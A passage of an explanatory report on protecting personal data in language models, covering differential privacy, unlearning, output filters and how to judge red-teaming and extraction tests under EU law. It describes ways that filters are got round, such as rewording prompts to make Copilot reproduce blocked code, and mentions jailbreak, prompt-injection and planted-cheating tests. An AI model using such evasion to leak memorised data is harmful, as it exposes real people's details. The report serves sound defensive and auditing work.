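Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, with differential privacy throughout. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers ran the usual test for discoverable extraction on about a million samples from the training data. They found no exact copies and no near-copies within a 10% edit distance, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount.

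Finding no memorised sequences in a million random samples is compatible with a memorisation rate of up to three in a million. The training data would fill nearly 13 billion such sequences, so up to about 38,000 of them could still be memorised. For a text that occupies a single sequence, the guarantee is better evidence than the test.

The privacy protection came with a large loss of ability. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe. Google compares VaultGemma's overall performance with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

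Private training can also make a model less factually accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same subjects. On AI topics, automated checks found support for 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with ε = 8. The model filled gaps with invented facts instead of leaving them out.

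Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pre-training in September 2026, and no larger model seems to have replaced it. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how computation, privacy and performance trade off. Google's practical conclusion, explained in *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), is to train a much smaller model on much larger batches than usual. That advice does not suit a company trying to build the most capable model on the market.

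Private fine-tuning is more practical. The garden centre could use it to protect its customers' emails, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents software for doing so. But it protects only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had memorised Ilse's forum post, the fine-tuned model would still contain the number, and *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security.

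### One sequence is not one person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence, while Ilse's number may appear in several. In the worst case, ε adds up across them:

| Sequences with her number | Combined ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | No useful limit |

Even a single web page may count more than once. Google sampled most documents fewer than three times but some up to seven, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate sequence. Sinha and McKenna state that the model can generally provide a fact that appears in many sequences, and it could hardly learn anything if it couldn't.

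They recommend protecting all of a user's data together when the developer knows which records belong to whom. Developers rarely know this for web pages, and it is difficult to establish even for email. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applied user-level protection to the Enron emails but left out received and forwarded messages, because these involve several people. If a neighbour quotes Ilse's number in a message, protecting everything Ilse wrote does not cover that message.

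A fair test plants the same secret in one, two, four and more sequences, with different text around it, and measures leakage for each number of sequences. Testing cannot prove that the guarantee holds, but it can expose faulty software. If an attack reliably found 5% of the secrets that each appeared in only one sequence, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the claim that ε is 2 would be wrong.

### Unlearning

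Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if certain records had never been in its training data, without the expense of retraining. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) gives the GDPR's right to erasure as one reason companies want unlearning.

A model that has unlearned records should be compared with one retrained without them. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) did this and found that an adversary could tell the two kinds of model apart. Telling them apart is not the same as recovering the records, but a trace can be enough to cause harm. Suppose a provider suppresses Ilse's number so strongly that it becomes the least probable of all ten million possible numbers. An attacker who suspects this can find it by ranking the numbers by probability and taking the last one.

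Details that a model seems to have forgotten can also return. Borkar and colleagues saw email addresses disappear from a model's outputs as training went on, then reappear after it trained on text with overlapping names. No one had tried to make the model unlearn these addresses, so the result is a reason not to rely on ordinary forgetting. Deliberate unlearning may be more reliable, since it sharply weakened Li and colleagues' recovery attack on small models.

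To test unlearning fairly, evaluators should prompt the model for the deleted detail in new wordings, rank that detail against other candidates by probability, and repeat both checks after further fine-tuning. They should also check for leaks about people who did not ask for deletion, since even full retraining exposed new addresses in Borkar and colleagues' study. Standard tools are still immature. Ribero's method checks whether two sets of observations come from different distributions, which could reveal incomplete unlearning, but Nachez reports in *Machine unlearning* that Google has not yet validated it on large language models.

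### Output filters

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes an output filter that perfectly prevents verbatim memorization as the paper defines it. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether the last ten tokens, including the new one, would match a string on a list taken from the training data. If they would, the model must choose a different token. The list for The Pile, a dataset of about 800 gigabytes, took up just 1.6 gigabytes because it included only strings that occurred at least ten times.

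The models still produced near-copies. When they were blocked from reproducing the exact wording, they changed the spacing, misspelled a word or wrote "&" for "and", then continued with the memorised text. Many of the closest copies that got through were lists of numbers, which suggests that this defence may not reliably protect telephone numbers.

Users can cause the same failure without any technical skill. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. With this option on, Copilot stopped when the researchers typed the start of a famous function from the video game *Quake*, but it wrote out the rest when they put a comment mark before each line or translated the variable names into French.

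Ilse's number would pass the ten-token filter even more easily. If her post appeared only once, it would not be on the list. Even if it were, "Ilse's number is 555 0142" shares no string of ten tokens with it. A filter that blocked everything resembling a telephone number would do better, but it would also stop the garden centre's chatbot from telling customers which number to call.

To test a filter fairly, red-teamers should vary the case, spacing, punctuation and language of their requests, and ask for digits as words or in reverse. They should score the answers on the digits, not the wording, and repeat the test with the filter off.

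### The defences compared

| Defence | What it reduces | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing personal data | Memorisation of the details it finds | Missed formats, private facts without a pattern, possible new exposure of other people | Loss of data that some uses need, such as health care |
| Deduplication | Memorisation of repeated text | Details that appear once, near-copies, short repeated passages | Processing the whole dataset |
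| Skipping tokens in the loss | Recitation of long passages | Short secrets, inconsistent copies, membership inference | About a third more training tokens if it skips one in four |
| Differential privacy | Influence of any one protected record, with a guarantee | Details spread over several records; pre-training data if only fine-tuning is private | Much lower ability, more computation, more invented facts |
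| Unlearning | Output of chosen records | Detectable traces, possible return after further training | Less than retraining, but success is hard to verify |
| Output filters | Exact copies in the product's answers | Altered copies, and everything in the parameters | Some harmless answers blocked |

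## How can one judge whether red-teaming meets the legal expectations?

EU law sets no pass mark for red-teaming. An official, an auditor or a business customer therefore has to judge what a provider's tests could have found, and what the provider did with the results. If a provider reports months of testing without a leak, the model may be safe, or the testers may not have tried the attacks that would have caused one.

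### Ten questions for a test report

In the table below, "duty" marks a requirement of binding law. The AI Act duties listed apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the GDPR duties only to organisations that handle personal data. "Good practice" marks an item from the Code of Practice, which signatories have promised to follow. Other providers can expect the AI Office to compare their tests with the Code.

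| Legal expectation | Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of failure | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: tests cover systemic risks and the security of personal data | Did anyone try to extract personal data, and if not, why not? | List of risks considered, with the reason for leaving any out | "Months of red-teaming" with no list of subjects | AI Act, duty for systemic risks; GDPR, duty for personal data |
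| Threat model: tests reflect realistic attackers | Who is the attacker, and what does that person already know? | Written profiles covering skill, budget, access and prior knowledge | Testers imitate only a curious customer | Code, good practice; GDPR, duty if the provider claims the model is anonymous |
| Access: testers can examine the model itself | Could they see token probabilities and switch off filters? | Model version, settings and permissions for each test | Every test went through the public chat window | Code, good practice |
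| Attack strength: methods reflect the state of the art | Which attacks did they run, and which did they leave out? | Dated list of attacks, and proof that they recover planted secrets | One well-known prompt, or last year's script | AI Act, duty |
| Sample size: results are statistically sound | How many records did they try, and how did they choose them? | Records in each group, attempts per record, upper bound on leakage | A percentage with no sample size | Code, good practice |
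| Matching rule: scores reflect the harm | Would "555-0142" count as a leak of "555 0142"? | Scoring script and a random sample of outputs | Only exact 50-token copies count | Code, good practice |
| Independence: qualified outsiders also test | Who paid the testers, chose the methods and wrote up the results? | Contract, names and the testers' own report | Unnamed testers and only the provider's summary | Code, good practice |
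| Retesting: tests keep up with changes | Did they test the version now on sale? | Version numbers, dates and a list of events that trigger a new test | The model, its tools or its filters changed after the last test | GDPR, duty; Code, good practice |
| Effect on the release: the provider acts on findings | What changed because of the tests? | Limits set before testing, dated decisions, a second test of each fix | Limits set after the results came in | AI Act, duty for systemic risks |
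| Records: the provider documents its tests | Could a second team repeat the test from the file? | Prompts, settings, outputs and failed attempts | A polished summary with no logs | AI Act, duty; GDPR, duty |

The scope of the testing should be checked first, because good statistics are of no use if the test covered the wrong thing. The AI Act defines systemic risk narrowly, so a provider may have a defensible reason under that Act for leaving out training-data extraction, but that reason does not help it under the GDPR. If the provider trained its model on scraped web pages, its file should address extraction separately for the data protection authority.

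Of the duties in the table, only those under the GDPR apply to the garden centre that fine-tuned a model on customer emails. It can still use the other questions on a smaller scale, for example by adding the details of a few invented customers to the emails before fine-tuning and checking whether the finished model reveals them.

For extraction, the most important part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. A stranger may have only Ilse Varga's name, while an opponent in a lawsuit may have a redacted copy of her emails. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends prompts that match the imagined attacker's experience. Testers can take these from recorded conversations with real users. The institute also calibrates its automatic scoring against the judgement of human experts, which is sensible whenever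 one model decides whether another has leaked something.

The institute's list of events that should prompt a new test applies well to extraction. It includes longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), new tools such as web search, and the opening of a fine-tuning API. Longer prompts and fine-tuning have helped researchers recover memorised text. The list also includes new methods from outside researchers, so a provider may need to retest a model it has not changed.

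The last thing to look for is a decision that the tests could have changed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must decide whether the risks are acceptable before continuing development, as well as before release. A decision record that begins in the week of the launch is therefore a bad sign. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) offer a longer list of questions covering the periods before, during and after an exercise, including how much risk the provider had been willing to accept, who is in charge of each fix, and how anyone will know that the fix works.

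AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* criticises companies because they typically compare test scores with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. An extraction rate also does not show the actual risk until someone converts it into the number of people affected.

### No leaks in 10,000 records

Suppose a provider's training data include 50 million records with personal data. Its testers choose 10,000 of these at random, give the model the opening of each one, and report that they extracted none. The formula applied earlier to repeated refusals also gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, the share of records that are extractable:

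p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000

At that rate, 15,000 of the 50 million records would be extractable. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot rule out 15,000, and Ilse's record could be one of them.

This calculation assumes that the test would have caught any extractable record in the sample. Small changes in how the provider ran the test can make the bound far worse:

| How the provider ran the test | Records that could still be extractable |
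|---|---|
| Random records with personal data, every leak caught | Up to 15,000 |
| An output filter left on, which hides 95% of leaks | Up to 300,000 |
| One sample per record, when each extractable record has a 1% chance of appearing | Up to 1.5 million |
| Random records from the whole dataset, of which 1 in 200 holds personal data | Up to 2.9 million |
| Hand-picked records | No bound |

With the filter on, the testers would see only one leak in 20, so the bound on what the parameters contain is 20 times as high. The original figure of 15,000 still describes the filtered product if attackers use the same prompts as the testers. It doesn't cover what someone could extract by rewording the request, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models, which people can run without the filter.

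Drawing one sample per record has a similar effect, because a single attempt misses 99 in 100 of the records that have a 1% chance of appearing. Testers can avoid this error by directly calculating the probability that the model outputs the true text.

In the fourth case, the provider chose its 10,000 records from all the training data, including recipes and computer code. Only about 50 of them would contain personal data. If testers found no leaks in those 50, the leakage rate could still be nearly 6%. A reader who saw only "no leaks in 10,000 records" could not know this, so the report must state which records the testers drew from.

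Hand-picked records give no statistical bound, but they can be a better test than a random sample. Extracting none of them is reassuring about the people at greatest risk if the testers chose the most repeated and unusual records, but it means very little if they chose ordinary records that appear once. The best design combines both approaches by sorting the records into groups and sampling each group at random. Suppose that 100,000 records appear more than 100 times. If the testers draw 10,000 of these at random and extract none, at most about 30 of the 100,000 could still be extractable by the same attack.

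Each of these bounds covers only the attack that the testers tried. Google, for example, found no memorised text when it tested about a million samples from VaultGemma. Outside researchers later obtained real people's details from the model with very short prompts, though they could not confirm that the details came from its training data. Testers can check an attack by planting secrets in the training data often enough that the model should memorise them. If the attack misses those secrets too, its failure to find other text is not evidence that the model memorised none.

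The original result's value depends on the legal question. It would be useful in a GDPR impact assessment, because it replaces a guess with a measured limit. It would not show that the model is anonymous, since the test for anonymity concerns the risk to each individual. Even lowering the bound to 50 people would take about three million random records. If the provider had listed leakage as a systemic risk, a single attack that relies on the opening words would probably not meet the state of the art that Article 55 requires.

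### What companies disclose

Companies publish a good deal about their tests for weapons, cyberattacks and deception, but much less about extraction. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies' testing by outsiders with the requirements of the Code. A companion table from the Future of Life Institute covers elicitation. These are the results for the five American and British companies:

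| Company and model | Longest outside access before release | Fullest access for outsiders | Elicitation methods disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Early versions of the model | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Version without filters or refusal training | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | API with safety filters off | Yes |
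| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Version without filters or refusal training | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No information | No information | No |

The other three companies were Chinese. None disclosed its elicitation methods, and only Z.ai reported any outside testing. The comparison did not include France's Mistral AI, Europe's best-known signatory of the Code.

OpenAI's longest outside test was shorter than the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate for most risks, while xAI's was longer. But xAI reported this in a survey and did not name its testers or disclose their methods, so its longer test is of little use to an assessor.

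An assessor can learn more from the details about independence than from the number of weeks. Google DeepMind let its outside testers choose their own methods, but it paid them and did not name them, and its own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the internal reports. OpenAI named its testers and allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to publish a full report. However, OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its own account, and the outside tests finished only after it had deployed the model widely inside the company. A test can still be reliable if the provider pays for it, since somebody has to. An assessor should worry more if the provider also controls the only published account.

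OpenAI named nine outside testers of GPT-5. Their listed subjects include biological weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage, deception, jailbreaks and psychosocial harm, but not the extraction of training data.

The elicitation methods also suit other purposes better than extraction testing, which needs its own number of attempts. OpenAI counted success in any of 12 attempts at some cybersecurity tasks, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50. Those numbers may be reasonable for a difficult task that takes the model an hour. But if a telephone number has a 1% chance of appearing in each reply, a tester would find the leak only 11% of the time with 12 attempts and 39% of the time with 50.

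*AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Reuters, 2025) reports that, according to the institute's wider index, the practices of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta were "far short of emerging global standards". The panel behind the index also found that none of the companies had a robust strategy for controlling superintelligent systems. Both findings concern safety practices in general, so they are weak evidence about leaks of personal data.

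### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public account of the model and its tests, describes jailbreak tests with several features that a good extraction test needs. OpenAI ran them without the public product's safeguards. Half of the fixed attack prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data, which reduces the chance that Astra had simply learned to resist familiar attacks. OpenAI also replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

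In another test, automated attackers adapted to Astra's answers over a conversation. When attackers were allowed *n* attempts, Astra passed only if it resisted all of them. This follows the same logic as measuring extraction over repeated attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran a similar test with instructions hidden in web pages and other material that an AI agent reads. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's previous model.

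When Astra made no attempt to cheat in a test with planted opportunities, OpenAI warned that this did not prove the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. Its public change log records, for example, that it corrected some health scores after finding a faulty setting.

Yet the card's sections on training data and robustness report no attempt to extract memorised text. OpenAI states there that it filters training data to reduce personal information, but gives no figure for what remains. The card also gives a rate of 4.5% for "data exfiltration" under the default instructions. This rate measures how often Astra disclosed information while working in simulated email, sales and messaging software, in situations that OpenAI had designed to cause mistakes, so it is not a privacy test of the model's parameters.

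Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, but no heading mentions memorisation, training data extraction or privacy. Anthropic reports that it removed duplicates from the training data, which should reduce memorisation, and that its crawler does not access pages that require a login. Neither statement shows how much the model memorised.

The card is better evidence on other rows of the assessment table. Anthropic states which version of the model each section covers. It ran most tests itself, but had outsiders test versions with and without harmlessness training. It also reports choosing a wider safety margin for its filters because it found that the model was better at cyberattacks. The filters still block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's filters did at launch. In a test of automated influence campaigns, Anthropic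 called its result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. An equally candid report on extraction testing would be valuable.

Anthropic released the next version on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), largely follows the order of the new system card and has no heading on training-data privacy either. He complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds still rest on "vibes" and asks what score would have triggered the next biological threshold, though he thinks most of the decisions turn out well. His question is the right one to ask any provider, because an outsider cannot tell whether a finding could have changed the release if nobody stated the threshold beforehand.

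Google DeepMind spreads its evidence over several documents. *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a short model card, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the evaluation approach. The company reports on dangerous capabilities separately, as in its frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. *Model cards*, the company's index of these documents, shows that the card for Gemini 4 Argon was updated on 13 October 2026 but gives no reason. An assessor has to establish which tests Google ran on the new model and which results it carried over from an older one.

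Companies have published results from memorisation tests. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 described a test that gave the models openings from training documents and counted exact and near-exact continuations. The VaultGemma report did the same, and Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gave rates of word-for-word memorisation. These tests mostly measured averages over random samples, so they would not answer the table's questions about the people most at risk, but they show that a developer can publish such figures without revealing its training data.

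A company may have tested for extraction without publishing the results. The Code lets signatories keep most of their Model Report confidential, and a GDPR file is not normally public. But a customer who has only the system card should not assume that the provider ran such a test. The customer should ask for the results, or at least for the number of records, the attacks used and the access the testers had.

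### Is red-teaming for show?

Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but achieve little. They studied six exercises on models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude, and found no agreement on what the testers should look for or what the company should report. Companies published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six exercises. For one of those three, the developer released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

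The choice of testers influenced the findings. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harmful output because it was easy to produce, so risks that are harder to elicit may have gone untested. Extraction of training data is especially likely to go untested, because recovering a telephone number may take thousands of identical requests and a search of the training data, whereas getting a chatbot to write an insult can take a minute. A volunteer at a public event would have little reason to attempt extraction.

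These criticisms are limited because the six exercises took place before the AI Act's testing duty applied, and Feffer and colleagues could judge only what companies had disclosed. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. They mainly object to policymakers and companies who offer "red-teaming" as an answer without specifying the test.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by a team at Microsoft, defends red-teaming while accepting that some scepticism about it is healthy. It argues that red-teaming goes beyond benchmarks because it imitates real attacks on complete products. The history of extraction attacks supports this argument. No standard benchmark would have asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, but doing so uncovered memorised text that ordinary prompts had missed. Red-teaming a complete product might also reveal that Ilse's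 number leaks from a connected customer database, which testing the model alone could never show.

Red-teaming is much weaker at measuring how often something happens. The AI Security Institute notes that expert red-teamers usually test each scenario only once, because their time is expensive. A sensible programme therefore uses people to discover an attack and software to repeat it on thousands of records. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* similarly treats red-teaming as a small part of a larger set of tools, and criticises current efforts for focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

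Making red-teaming a legal duty also gives a provider that fears a fine a reason to choose gentle testers and stop early. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning by Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people may share less about weaknesses if they treat it as one. A provider can also look compliant more easily by adopting the right wording than by testing. METR (2025) has published a template for a safety framework, with passages keyed to the Code's measures on elicitation, scientific rigour and open-ended testing. The template helps a company that intends to test its models, but a company could adopt every sentence and run no extraction test. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* on OpenAI's outline of how its practices match the Code. The outline can similarly guide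 what to ask for, but it does not replace test results.

Officials can reduce providers' incentive to find nothing by treating a report that describes several leaks, the fixes and a second round of attacks as better evidence than one that reports no leaks. They could reserve their suspicion for providers that cannot explain what would have counted as a failure. The AI Act allows this, since a provider breaches the testing duty by testing badly or failing to act, not by discovering a weakness.

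### European and ISO standards

A technical standard could settle some of these questions, for example by setting a minimum sample size or a method for scoring near-copies. As of late 2026, no harmonised European standard does this for Article 55, so providers still rely on the Code or on their own justification. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on standards for high-risk systems, including one on cybersecurity to support Article 15.

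Another European body, ETSI, has issued baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in the standard EN 304 223. A provider can use them to organise its security work, but a European standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the Commission requested it and has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Certification is evidence that a company has procedures for handling risks, but an auditor can award it without anyone having red-teamed a particular model. ISO and the IEC have also been working on guidance about security threats to AI systems (ISO/IEC 27090) and a specification for red-teaming (ISO/IEC TS 42119-7). A provider that cites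 either document should state which version it followed and whether that version was a draft.

For leaks of personal data, the CNIL's PANAME library may be more useful in the short term than any of these, because it contains attacks that a company can run. In its early guide, the AI Security Institute considered the science too immature for independent tests to certify a model as safe. Extraction is easier to measure than most of the dangers the institute had in mind, because a tester can compare an output with the training record. Even so, a standard with a fixed list of attacks would soon fall behind the research. A useful standard would have to specify how to choose, count and report attacks while leaving the list open.
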